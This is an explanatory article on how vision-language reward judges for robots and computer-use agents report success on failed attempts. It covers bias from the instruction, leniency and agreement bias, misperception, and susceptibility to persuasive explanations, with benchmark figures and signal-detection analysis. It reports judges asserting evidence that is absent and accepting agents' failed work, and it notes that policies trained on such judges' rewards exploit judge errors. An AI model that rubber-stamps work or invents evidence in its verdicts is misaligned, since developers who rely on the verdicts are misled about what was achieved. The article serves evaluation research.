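# Detecting multimodal reward judges that answer from the instruction instead of the evidence

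## What does a reward judge do, and what does it mean to answer from the instruction?

A reward judge is a model that takes a text and a visual recording and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use that output as a reward in training, as a filter on data, or as an evaluation result. Most current reward judges are vision-language models (VLMs), which are neural networks that take images and text as input and produce text. The input text usually contains an instruction, which is the task given to a robot or a software agent. The recording shows what happened next, in photographs, video or screenshots.

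In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trying things and receiving a reward for good outcomes, so something has to judge every attempt. Engineers used to write the reward by hand for each new task, for instance as a distance to the target plus a condition that the gripper has let go. People can judge recordings of the attempts instead, but a single robot experiment can produce thousands of them. A VLM can in principle judge any task that can be described in a sentence. This approach has spread quickly, and *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods for robots alone.

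In one real recording, a robot arm in a kitchen is told to put an apple in a bowl. It lifts the apple but drops it about 63 seconds in, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (*FailBench*, 2026) gave this recording to Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight VLM from Google, and the model answered that the attempt had succeeded. In a verification step in its written reasoning, it wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl.

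A *false success* is a verdict of success on an attempt that failed. One of several possible causes is that the judge based its verdict on the instruction, and the recording made no difference. For example, a judge may report that a robot put an apple in a bowl because robots usually manage such tasks.

### What judges read and return

Reward judges differ in the text they receive, in the visual evidence, and in the question that their output answers.

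| Kind | Text | Visual evidence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success detector | The instruction, often rephrased as a question | A final image, a clip or the whole attempt | Yes or no: is the apple in the bowl? |
| Progress model | The instruction | One frame, the frames so far, or a before-and-after pair | How far the task has come at each moment, say 0.5 when the gripper holds the apple |
| Preference reward model | A question and a written response | The image that the question is about | A score, which should be higher for the better of two responses |
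| Scorer of generated images or video | The prompt that asked for the picture or clip | The generated picture or clip | How well it matches the prompt, often beside a score for realism |

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) gave the success detector its common form in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. They cut recordings into eight-frame clips and paired each clip with a template question, "Did the robot successfully {task}?" Human raters had marked the moment of success, and a clip counted as a "yes" if it ended in a successful state. The team then fine-tuned Flamingo, an early VLM, to answer the question. Some later detectors give a grade instead of a yes or no. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models that grade a whole episode from 1 to 5.

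Progress is harder to judge than success because the same frame can belong to different stages of a task. An apple just above the bowl may be on its way in or out. Some progress models therefore compare two moments and return a signed change in progress. Others need no training. TOPReward, for example, asks an existing VLM whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the word "true" as the score.

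A preference reward model scores answers about an image rather than scoring actions. In *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), each training example holds an image *v*, a question *q* and two answers, one of which an annotator preferred. The model scores each answer separately, and training minimises −log σ(*r*(*v*, *q*, preferred) − *r*(*v*, *q*, rejected)), where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

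Scorers of generated video have become important in robotics because developers now use such video to test robots. A world model generates a video predicting what would happen if the robot acted in a certain way, and a judge decides whether the predicted attempt succeeds. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, that this requires judging both whether the attempt succeeds and whether the video matches what the real robot would do. For example, a generated clip can show an apple landing in a bowl when the real arm would have dropped it.

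Judges also evaluate software agents that operate a computer, and designers disagree about how much text to give these judges. The model in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) receives only the user's instruction and a sequence of screenshots. The verifier in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) also receives the agent's full history of actions.

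### What the verdict is for

The most direct use of a judge's verdict is as a reward for training the policy, which is the program that controls the robot. Verdicts can also filter training data. RoboCat, one of the systems in the survey by Wan and colleagues, practises a new task by itself, and a verifier selects which of its attempts are used for further training. Judges also evaluate policies. AutoEval runs a policy unattended on a real robot, stops after a fixed time and applies a learned success classifier to the final state. Other systems use a judge to choose among candidate actions or to decide when the robot should try again.

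If the judge passes the dropped apple, the attempt earns a reward, enters the training data as a good example, or raises the success rate that a laboratory reports, depending on the judge's role. Navasardyan and colleagues observe that developers typically treat the verdict as ground truth in all these roles. But some roles need a more accurate judge than others. Choosing or filtering attempts requires only that better ones score higher, as Liang and colleagues note, whereas training a policy against the reward favours behaviour that exploits the judge's errors.

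Counting false successes is not enough to grade a judge, because a judge that always answers "failure" never commits one. Plain accuracy is also misleading when one outcome dominates. The usual remedy is *balanced accuracy*, the mean of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, under which any constant answer scores 0.5. For example, the developers of RoboFAC-7B, a VLM fine-tuned to analyse robot failures, reported 80.6% accuracy on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. Navasardyan and colleagues ran the model on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source. It classified all 30 failures correctly, but it also classified 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its balanced accuracy was (1.00 + 0.07)/2, or 0.53.

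### The error, defined by an intervention

A judge answers from the instruction if its score varies from one instruction to another but hardly changes when, under the same instruction, a recording of failure replaces a recording of success. If *s*(*q*, *v*) is the judge's score for recording *v* under instruction *q*, then *s*(*q*, success) ≈ *s*(*q*, failure). Requiring the score to vary between instructions excludes a judge that answers "yes" to everything.

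This definition concerns how the judge behaves when its input changes. It does not rely on the judge's explanation, since an explanation can describe an apple that is not there. A single recording cannot establish the error either. Gemma's verdict on the dropped apple might have come from the instruction, but the verdict would be the same if the model had mistaken some other object for the apple.

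For a judge that answers yes or no, the size of the effect is the share of successful attempts it accepts minus the share of failed attempts it accepts. Within one instruction, this equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, and a judge that ignores the recording gets zero. Across several instructions, such a judge can score well above zero. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts at putting apples in bowls and 10 of 100 attempts at threading a needle. A judge that sees no recording and answers "yes" for apples and "no" for needles has a balanced accuracy of 0.9 over the two tasks together, but 0.5 on each alone.

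Three other errors produce verdicts that are easy to confuse with this one.

Some judges ignore the instruction and reward any smooth motion. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 for moment-by-moment rewards for a video of a robot "unfolding the shirt", but the video showed a robot folding a shirt. The model wrote a short program that scored each frame by its average pixel difference from the previous frame, so movement counted as progress. The scores came from the recording and would have been the same for "fold the shirt" or any other instruction. This is close to the opposite of answering from the instruction, although Memmel and colleagues call it confirmation bias and the model did leave a false premise unchallenged.

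A judge that ignores the video and a judge that ignores the instruction can both give a high score to a video that doesn't match its instruction, so a mismatch test alone cannot tell them apart. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines this test with one in which the video stops early. If a judge accepts the mismatched video but lowers its score when a video of the correct task stops early, the video does affect its score, and the error is in how it uses the instruction.

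**Misperceiving the scene.** In another recording from Navasardyan and colleagues, grapes seem to sit between the robot's jaws from one camera, but two other cameras show them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and reported a successful grasp. The VLM judge in *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, also wrongly reported success when an action looked successful in the history but another window hid the actual result. Such a judge uses the recording but misreads it, or fills in what the recording does not show. An evaluator can check for this by substituting an obvious failure, such as the apple on the floor in full view. A judge that had only misperceived the scene should now answer "no", while one that answers from the instruction will still say "yes".

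**General leniency.** A lenient judge can distinguish success from failure but needs very little evidence to accept. It might score the apple in the bowl 0.9 and the dropped apple 0.6, then answer "yes" to both because its threshold is 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would fix this judge, but no threshold can fix one that scores both recordings 0.85. In signal detection terms, the lenient judge has a low *acceptance threshold* and the other has no *discriminability*. A judge's written reasoning sometimes hints at leniency. On a failed attempt to stack objects, Gemma's reasoning ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." Navasardyan and colleagues found several such traces, in which the judge assumed success unless there was evidence of failure. They read only a small share of the errors, without a fixed protocol, and claim no statistical support for the pattern.

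### Prior and evidence

Bayes' rule separates what the instruction contributes to a verdict from what the recording contributes:

log odds of success = log prior odds given the instruction + log likelihood ratio of the recording

The prior odds are the odds of success before anyone looks at the recording. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the recording if the attempt succeeded, divided by its probability if the attempt failed. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of success, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

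Suppose the robot succeeds with apples 80% of the time, so the prior odds of success are 4 to 1. The arm hides the bowl at the decisive moment, and recordings like this one are half as common among successes as among failures. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/2, which makes the posterior odds 4 × 1/2 = 2 to 1 and the probability of success about 67%. A calibrated judge, one whose stated probabilities match the real frequencies, still answers "success" even though the recording is evidence of failure. With this prior, it would answer "failure" only if the likelihood ratio were below 1/4.

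Counting the cases confirms the arithmetic. Of 100 attempts, 80 succeed and 20 fail. If such a recording occurs in 30% of the successes and 60% of the failures, it occurs 24 times with the apple in the bowl and 12 times without. A forecaster who must guess the outcome for these 36 recordings should say "success", because always saying "success" is wrong 12 times and always saying "failure" is wrong 24 times.

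When used as a reward, the same answer gives credit for twelve dropped apples. A reward has to distinguish between attempts at the same task, but the prior is the same for every attempt because it was set before the robot moved. It adds a constant to every score, which cannot help rank the attempts but can push failed ones over the threshold. On a task with a low prior, a good attempt may go unrewarded. For example, at a prior of 0.2, a recording that favours success two to one still leaves a probability of only 0.33.

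The prior also depends more on who made the attempts than on the task. One of the sources Navasardyan and colleagues used is RH20T, in which people steered the robots and 11,633 of 12,471 labelled attempts succeeded. In PhAIL, where trained policies moved items from bin to bin, 31 of 524 attempts succeeded. For a recording with a likelihood ratio of 1/2, the probability of success should be about 0.87 at the first success rate and 0.03 at the second. A policy's success rate changes during training, so a prior that was accurate at the start will not stay accurate.

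Judges can easily learn a high prior for success because failures are scarce in the data. Lee and colleagues describe the large public robot collections as heavily skewed towards successful demonstrations, and Song and colleagues report the same of public data on computer use. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard an untuned VLM's score for a robot's progress as a "semantic prior" rather than a calibrated reward.

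A calibrated judge is still useful if it reports a probability instead of a bare yes or no. Within a task, the probability still ranks attempts correctly, because the posterior rises with the likelihood ratio. Anyone who knows the prior can divide the posterior odds by the prior odds to recover the likelihood ratio. The prior does harm when the probability is thresholded, or compared between tasks or policies with different success rates. A calibrated judge also does not make the error defined above. Given a clear view of the apple on the floor, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1/100, its probability of success drops from 0.8 to 0.04.

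One can describe an actual judge by putting weights into the equation:

judge's log odds = *c* + *a* × log prior odds + *b* × log likelihood ratio

A calibrated forecaster has *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0. A generally lenient judge has a large *c*. A judge that answers from the instruction has a positive *a* and a *b* near zero, so even the clearest recording barely changes its judgment. For a reward, the best weight on the prior is *a* = 0. This sketch leaves out two of the look-alikes. A judge that misperceives the scene computes the likelihood ratio from a wrong reading of the recording, and a judge that rewards motion computes it for the wrong event.

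### When text is fair evidence

A judge still needs the instruction, because it specifies what would count as success. Without it, nobody could say whether an apple in a bowl is a good result. But the instruction is written before the attempt and is the same whether the apple lands in the bowl or on the floor, so it carries no information that could distinguish one attempt at the task from another.

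Although an agent's log of its own actions is text, it is evidence because it describes the attempt being judged. The false successes in *WindowsWorld* show that such a log can still be misleading.

The text given to a preference reward model includes the response it judges. A response that contradicts itself or doesn't address the question is worse whatever the image shows, so a judge may fairly mark it down without the image. Other cues in the text indicate quality only by accident. Length is one example, and its relation to quality changes direction between data sets. In the three preference data sets that Li and colleagues examined, the preferred answer was the longer one in 67.8% of cases in RLHF-V, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 31.5% in POVID. POVID's bad answers are good ones with invented details inserted, so a model can learn to penalise extra description without comparing it with the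 image.

Length in these data sets is a *shortcut*. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For reward judges, it is more useful to define a shortcut narrowly, as a pattern in the data that predicts the label without the evidence the label describes. The wording of an instruction is a shortcut for a success detector whenever some tasks succeed more often than others. For a preference reward model, one has to check whether each cue in the text bears on the quality of the response or only reflects how somebody built the data set.

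Researchers ran into the same problem from about 2016 in visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a written question about an image. If most bananas in a data set are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" to a question about a banana's colour without using the picture, and score well. Researchers devised three tests for this: withhold the image, pair one question with two images that call for different answers, and split the data so that the common answers differ between training and test. Du and colleagues treat a success detector as a VQA model with one question template and two possible answers. If a task usually succeeds, the detector can likewise score well by reporting success without using the visual evidence, but how often the task succeeds depends on the robot as well as on the question.

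## How often do judges report success that did not happen, and is the cause leniency or blindness?

The broadest evidence on robot judges comes from FailBench, the benchmark that includes the dropped apple. Navasardyan and colleagues screened about 30 public collections of robot recordings and kept 14 (12 from real robots and 2 from simulation). Each collection had to show complete attempts, include outcome labels, and add a task, robot or type of failure that the others lacked. From these, the team drew 2,197 attempts (1,176 failures and 1,021 successes) and used the original collectors' labels. They inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any attempt whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

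About 75% of the failures happened naturally, while a person or a trained policy was controlling the robot. In most of the others, somebody made the mistake on purpose or altered a recording of a success. Natural failures are a more realistic test, because a judge can learn to recognise the signs of staging. They are also often harder to notice. A peg may stop just short of its hole, or a gripper may look closed but hold nothing.

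The team tested 13 detectors. Six are general-purpose VLMs (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma-4-31B-it, GPT-4o and three sizes of Qwen3-VL-Thinking), two were trained for general robot work, and five are specialist failure detectors. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77 across the sources, followed by Gemma with 0.75. On contact-rich assembly, where the outcome may depend on a few dozen pixels, no detector exceeded 0.60.

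Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so a judge that scores 0.77 could have a false success rate, the share of failed attempts it accepts, anywhere from 0% to 46%. One FailBench source gives the rate directly because it contains only failures, 30 scripted episodes in a household kitchen. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 of them, GPT-4o 14 and Gemma 8. RoboReward-8B, a grading model from Lee and colleagues, accepted all 30. These counts are rough, since Gemini accepted 13 instead of 18 when it was run again for a later experiment.

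Some detectors make the opposite error and report failures that did not happen. ViFailback-8B and RoboFAC-7B both answer "failure" to almost everything. Of the attempts that at least one of them misjudged, both misjudged 82%. For RoboFAC-7B and the smallest Qwen model, that overlap is only 4%, although both score close to chance. Since RoboFAC-7B's errors are nearly all successes judged as failures, the Qwen model's must be nearly all failures judged as successes.

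### What the reasoning traces suggest

Gemma's written reasoning contains signs of both leniency and poor perception. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the reasoning often identified the doubtful point, but the model accepted the attempt anyway. When a robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning left open whether the toy was in the drawer or just at it, yet Gemma reported success. As in the failed stacking attempt described earlier, it counted the attempt as a success unless failure was proven.

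Gemma also reported an apple in an empty bowl, which is harder to explain as leniency because no frame showed an apple there. Other errors suggest that it judged the robot's approach and overlooked the result. It accepted a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. It also accepted attempts in which a bowl lay upside down throughout the recording.

Among the errors the team inspected, those the detectors caught mostly involved a robot handling the wrong object, which a judge that ignored the recording could not catch. Those the detectors missed were mostly slipped grasps or objects released in the wrong place.

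All the traces come from one model, so this informal reading does not show whether other judges share its habits. The team found that Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. They conclude that too little reasoning on hard cases does not explain the errors. But Gemma may reason longer because a recording is hard, so the comparison does not show whether more reasoning about the same recording would help.

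### Agreement bias on web and desktop tasks

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) studied the same tendency to report success in judges of computer-use agents and named it *agreement bias*. The study collected about 1,300 attempts from two agents, one that succeeded in 47% of its attempts at web tasks such as shopping and another that succeeded in 22% of its attempts at desktop tasks. Each judge received the task, the screenshots and the agent's actions, and chose between success, partial success and failure. Only "success" counted as acceptance. Scripts with access to the state of the website or computer supplied the reference labels.

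In one typical error, the task was to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent searched for the product, put the first result in the cart and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out. The judge accepted this and wrote a justification for it.

Andrade and colleagues measure bias as the average of the judge's verdict minus the reference label, where success counts as 1 and anything else as 0. A positive value means that the judge reports more successes than there were. The value also depends on how often the agent fails. A judge that is wrong about 20% of successes and 20% of failures leans in neither direction, but on the desktop tasks, where 78% of attempts failed, its bias would be 0.78 × 0.20 − 0.22 × 0.20, or about +0.11. The team also reports separate acceptance rates for successes and for failures, which are not affected by the failure rate.

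The paper describes its coverage as more than 13 model families, and its main comparison has 14 configurations of models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta. All 14 did worse on failures than on successes. GPT-5, the strongest, detected 78% of failures, so its false success rate was 22%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite detected 34%, well below the "as low as 50%" in the paper's summary. Flash-Lite also accepted 96% of the real successes, so these judges can still look good on other measures.

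The bias persisted across 28 scoring templates, which included numerical scales, true-or-false statements and lettered options, with reordered and reworded labels. Scores stayed near the top of the scale, and the judge rarely chose "uncertain" when a template offered it. On one template that asked for a confidence from 1 to 10, 74% of the scores for web tasks fell in the top tenth of the range, although fewer than half of the attempts had succeeded. A plain choice between success and failure increased the bias, perhaps because the judge could no longer label doubtful cases "partial success".

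Extra reasoning helped somewhat. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 47% of failures on the web and 63% on the desktop with ordinary step-by-step instructions, and 55% and 73% with its built-in reasoning set to the maximum. A majority vote over eight answers changed almost nothing, because voting only helps when the most common answer is right, and a single sampled verdict on failed web tasks was right 48% of the time.

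Using a different model as the judge did not remove the bias toward reporting success, but the detection rate depended on which models were paired. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 47% of failures by a web agent built on the same model, and 63% of failures by agents built on the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash detected only 28% of failures by the 2.5 Flash agent. A stronger agent's failures may be harder to detect because they look more like successes.

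The evidence on robots is more limited. In one simulated task, a robot had to assemble a stand and hang a wrench on it. Every 20 steps, a judge compared the first and latest images and could make the policy plan again. The policy completed 24% of its attempts without the judge and 16% with it. Andrade and colleagues attribute the drop to agreement bias, but each condition had only 50 attempts, so the difference is four completions.

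By contrast, a more recent result points away from leniency. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a VLM judge accepted 15.4% of failures on Android phone tasks, 27.9% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld and 24.8% on scientific software, but it also rejected between a quarter and two fifths of the real successes.

Measured rates of false success depend on the reference labels. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, an expert rechecked 30 attempts that human annotators of another benchmark had marked as successful and judged 8 of them to be failures. In one of the 8, the agent had to find an item shown in a desktop screenshot but chose a screenshot from a mobile phone. If a judge also accepts such an attempt, the benchmark counts its verdict as correct, so lenient labels can hide false successes.

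### Measuring discriminability and threshold

Signal detection theory quantifies a judge's discriminability and acceptance threshold. It assumes that the judge reduces each attempt to a single amount of evidence, which follows a bell curve for failures and another of the same width, but with a higher average, for successes. The judge answers "success" when the evidence exceeds its threshold.

Two observed rates are enough to estimate where the averages and the threshold lie. Let *H* be the share of successes that the judge accepts, and *F* the share of failures that it accepts. Then:

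d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the two averages, and is zero for a judge that accepts successes and failures equally often. The acceptance threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the averages. At c = 0 the two error rates are equal, and a negative c means the judge is lenient. The symbol c is standard for this threshold and is unrelated to the constant *c* in the earlier log-odds equation.

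A judge might see 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put an apple in a bowl, and accept 90 of the successes and 50 of the failures. Its d′ would be 1.28 − 0 = 1.28, and its c would be −½ (1.28 + 0) = −0.64. Moving the threshold to the midpoint would leave d′ unchanged, but the judge would accept about 74 successes and 26 failures. This would remove nearly half of its false successes but make it reject about 16 more real ones.

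A second judge also accepts 50 of the failures, but only 55 of the successes, so its d′ is 0.13 and its c is −0.06. Its false success rate is the same as the first judge's, but a new threshold would not help. This judge is blind in the sense that it barely distinguishes successes from failures, whether it ignores the recording or processes it but fails to interpret it.

The same formulas apply to the published rates. The first four rows below combine web and desktop tasks, and the last two cover OSWorld alone, with attempts by different agents.

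| Judge | Source of the rates | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Andrade and colleagues | 96% | 66% | 1.34 | −1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Andrade and colleagues | 94% | 45% | 1.68 | −0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, maximum reasoning | Andrade and colleagues | 92% | 36% | 1.76 | −0.52 |
| GPT-5, maximum reasoning | Andrade and colleagues | 86% | 22% | 1.85 | −0.15 |
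| GPT-4.1, OSWorld | Andrade and colleagues | 93% | 24% | 2.18 | −0.38 |
| VLM judge, OSWorld | *VeriCUA* | 75% | 28% | 1.26 | −0.04 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash without extra reasoning accepts twice as many failures as GPT-5, but its d′ is only slightly lower, so most of the difference between them is in the threshold. Extra reasoning moved Gemini's threshold part of the way toward zero and barely changed its d′.

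If leniency is the problem, a stricter threshold should reduce false successes. Andrade and colleagues tested this on web tasks, using 605 attempts with known outcomes to set the threshold. A threshold on the judge's stated confidence had almost no effect, because too many scores were bunched at the top for any threshold to separate them. They also asked the judge for eight verdicts on each attempt and set a threshold on the share of "success" verdicts. The judge then detected 68% of failures, up from 41%, but accepted 77% of successes, down from 92%. By the formulas above, d′ stayed at about 1.2 and c moved from −0.82 to −0.14.

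For this judge, leniency accounted for a little under half of the false successes. It still accepted 32% of failures after the correction, and a stricter threshold would have rejected even more of the real successes.

### Newer robot judges

FailBench does not include the strongest models of late 2026. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, tested several of them while developing a new open-weight judge. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each received the instruction and four frames of the attempt. They reached a balanced accuracy of 92% to 93% on 268 attempts with the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, but only 74% to 79% on 459 attempts from other laboratories and robots. Chen calls these laboratories "unseen" because they were absent from the new judge's training data. The general-purpose models more likely scored lower there because the recordings are harder to judge.

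Chen also reports AUROC, the probability that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so comparing it with balanced accuracy shows how much accuracy a badly placed threshold loses. All three models had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.87 on the harder set. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, the best possible balanced accuracy for that AUROC is about 78%. Astra scored 77.8% and Sol 79.1%, so a different threshold would improve them little. Their remaining errors come from a limited ability to tell success from failure, or from four frames that miss the decisive moment.

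Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.9%, which suggests that its threshold lowered its score by about four points. The drop was much larger for Robometer-4B, a robot reward model that received the full video. Its AUROC of 0.82 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 74%, but it scored 60%. These figures do not show whether the threshold was too lenient or too strict, because they combine both kinds of error.

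Some recordings do not show whether the task succeeded. In a separate set of 200 videos from the robotics community, Chen's human labeller marked 65 as unclear and left them out of the scores. A judge that gives a confident verdict on such a video must be relying on something other than visible evidence of the outcome.

### A plausible explanation moves the threshold

The results so far compare judges on fixed inputs. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead varied one part of the text. Judges in their benchmark, JUPE, decide whether an answer to a question about an image is correct. They see the same image, question and answer, either with or without an explanation that supports the answer.

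The main test has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke invented details. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. It also produced two kinds of ordinary explanation, each 80 to 100 words long. One is a plain justification written after the answer, and the other is the step-by-step reasoning produced with it. One explanation, for a question about which country in a chart ends with the second-lowest GDP per person, compares the ends of the lowest lines before settling on Ethiopia.

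The team tested 14 judges, among them GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna, three Gemini 3 models and open models from the Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. When answers came without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong ones on average. Adding a plain justification reduced this rate by 12.7 percentage points, and adding step-by-step reasoning reduced it by 13.8. Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer more than a third of the time once a supporting explanation was added.

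The judges also became more willing to accept correct answers. Their average threshold moved toward acceptance by 0.39 with plain justifications and 0.45 with step-by-step reasoning. Average d′ rose by less than 0.1, and the confidence intervals for that change include zero. The explanations therefore made the judges more lenient without clearly changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

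Most of this change does not show up in overall accuracy. With plain justifications, a typical judge rejected about 12 fewer of the 96 wrong answers and accepted about 9 more of the 84 correct ones. The net loss was about 3 answers in 180, so accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Gemma 3-27B's accuracy rose even though it accepted more wrong answers.

Cai and colleagues used two controls to check whether any added text would have the same effect. The first was a vacuous explanation that mentioned "key visual elements" and "spatial arrangement" without naming anything in the image. It moved the threshold slightly (by 0.08) toward rejection. The second was an explanation borrowed from another question in the same domain, such as a passage on disease in Tajikistan attached to a question about GDP. It moved the threshold by 0.95 toward rejection, and the judges rejected 54% of the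 correct answers. The image and the answer had not changed, so the verdict depended on whether the text appeared to support the answer.

Two judges did not become more lenient on the first set of questions when they saw an explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter, by about the same amount with ordinary and vacuous explanations, so the supporting content made no apparent difference. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when it saw an explanation, and its d′ rose by 0.50 with plain justifications. But it also improved with vacuous text, and explanations made it more lenient on a second set of questions, about locating objects in photographs.

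Poor perception cannot fully explain why judges accept wrong answers. When asked directly, the judges answered 93% of a set of easy questions correctly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to these questions, but only 77% when the answers came with explanations written to persuade. The judges did use the images, since replacing an image with a blank usually lowered d′.

Visual annotations, like text, can make judges accept more wrong answers. On the questions about locating objects, the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain one. When a red box also marked the object that the answer named, the rate fell to 50.3%. The box showed that the object was there, but not that it was the right answer.

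JUPE is limited evidence about reward judges. It uses still images and written answers, whereas a success detector for robots usually receives no explanation. Among reward judges, the closest parallel is a computer-use judge that reads the agent's own account of its work. Cai and colleagues ran the judges at the lowest reasoning setting, but explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers in a separate test that asked the judges to reason before answering. They tested no Claude or GPT-6 series models.

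### One false success rate, several causes

A false success rate is often what a developer most needs to know, but it does not show whether the cause is leniency or blindness. On OSWorld, GPT-4.1 accepted 24% of failures and the judge in *VeriCUA* accepted 28%. According to the table, GPT-4.1 distinguished successes from failures well but was lenient, while the *VeriCUA* judge distinguished them less well and was almost neutral. A stricter threshold would therefore help GPT-4.1 much more than the *VeriCUA* judge.

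Measuring how often a judge accepts real successes, as well as failures, separates its threshold from its ability to tell the two apart, but a low threshold has more than one explanation. A judge might add a fixed amount of evidence whenever the instruction mentions apples and bowls, because that task usually succeeds. Within that task alone, the results would be the same as with a lower threshold. The shift in JUPE is ambiguous in the same way, because the judge may treat an explanation as evidence or may require less evidence when one is present.

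Calculating c separately for each instruction can help distinguish general leniency from reliance on the instruction. A generally lenient judge has a low c on every task. A judge that relies on the instruction has a low c for tasks that usually succeed, such as putting apples in bowls, and a high c for tasks that usually fail, such as threading a needle. This pattern is not conclusive, because the outcome is harder to see in some tasks than in others.

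Pooling tasks inflates d′ just as it inflates balanced accuracy. The judge described earlier, which answers "yes" for apples and "no" for needles without seeing a recording, has a pooled d′ of 2.56, higher than any value in the table, and a c of zero.

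## What can a judge score when the recording is removed?

A *blind baseline* is the score a predictor reaches without the recording. For example, the judge that answers "yes" for apples and "no" for needles has a balanced accuracy of 0.9 over the two tasks together. A success detector that receives every video and also scores 0.9 on those tasks may be using the video, but its score is not evidence that it does.

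### From question-only models to blind agents

The original VQA data set came with blind baselines, which are scores for models that received only the question, according to Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. On Visual7W, a multiple-choice data set, models given only the question and the candidate answers were competitive with models that also received the image.

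Language researchers applied the same check to natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure. The researcher deletes all but a chosen part of the input from the training and test sets, trains a new model from scratch and tests it. On SNLI, a large inference data set, the paper's classifier chose the right answer 88.3% of the time with both sentences and 70.1% with the second sentence alone. One likely reason for the 70.1% is that the paid workers who wrote the second sentences may have reused certain words whenever they needed a contradiction.

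In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) extended the method to agents that move through simulated houses. They retrained published models with either the camera input or the language input replaced by zeros. In the Embodied Question Answering benchmark, an agent finds an object and answers a question about it, such as what colour the bathtub is. Always giving the most common answer scored 19.8%, a model with the question but no vision scored 48.8%, and the full model scored 64.0%. Vision therefore added only 15 points to what the question alone gave, although the full model beat the most common answer by 44. The designers had filtered out easy questions, but half of the bathtubs were still grey, a pattern that a model can learn without vision.

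A second benchmark, IQUAD V1, shows that careful construction can prevent this. It uses randomly generated scenes, so the same question has different answers in different scenes. The question-only model scored 41.7%, no better than the simplest baseline, while the full model scored 88.3%.

In a navigation benchmark, agents followed written directions through photographed homes. In homes that were not in the training data, an agent without a camera reached the goal 22.1% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the full model, which had one. The ranking reversed when the agents practised on routes they had chosen themselves instead of always following the correct one, with the full model scoring 21.8% and the blind one 13.9%. A blind agent can outscore the full model because the full model learned badly, not only because the task doesn't require vision.

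Thomason and colleagues also tested agents that received only their previous action and a list of available moves, without images or directions. These agents still beat the published simple baselines on two of the three navigation tasks. If a judge of computer use also reads the agent's action log, it still has that log when the screenshots are hidden. Such a judge needs two blind scores, one with the instruction alone and one with the instruction and the log.

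### Training a probe on the test set

Asking a large language model to answer without the image shows what it can guess from prior knowledge, but not what it could learn from patterns in a particular benchmark. Brown and colleagues measure this learning with the Test-set Stress-Test. They divide a benchmark's test questions into five parts, fine-tune a text-only model (Qwen2-7B) on the questions and answers in four of them, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so every question is scored with a model that wasn't trained on it. The difference between this score and the model's score before fine-tuning is what the model learned from the test set.

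| Benchmark | Text-only score before training | Text-only score after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about video) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (depth, position and counting) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (selected to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (university-level exam questions) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

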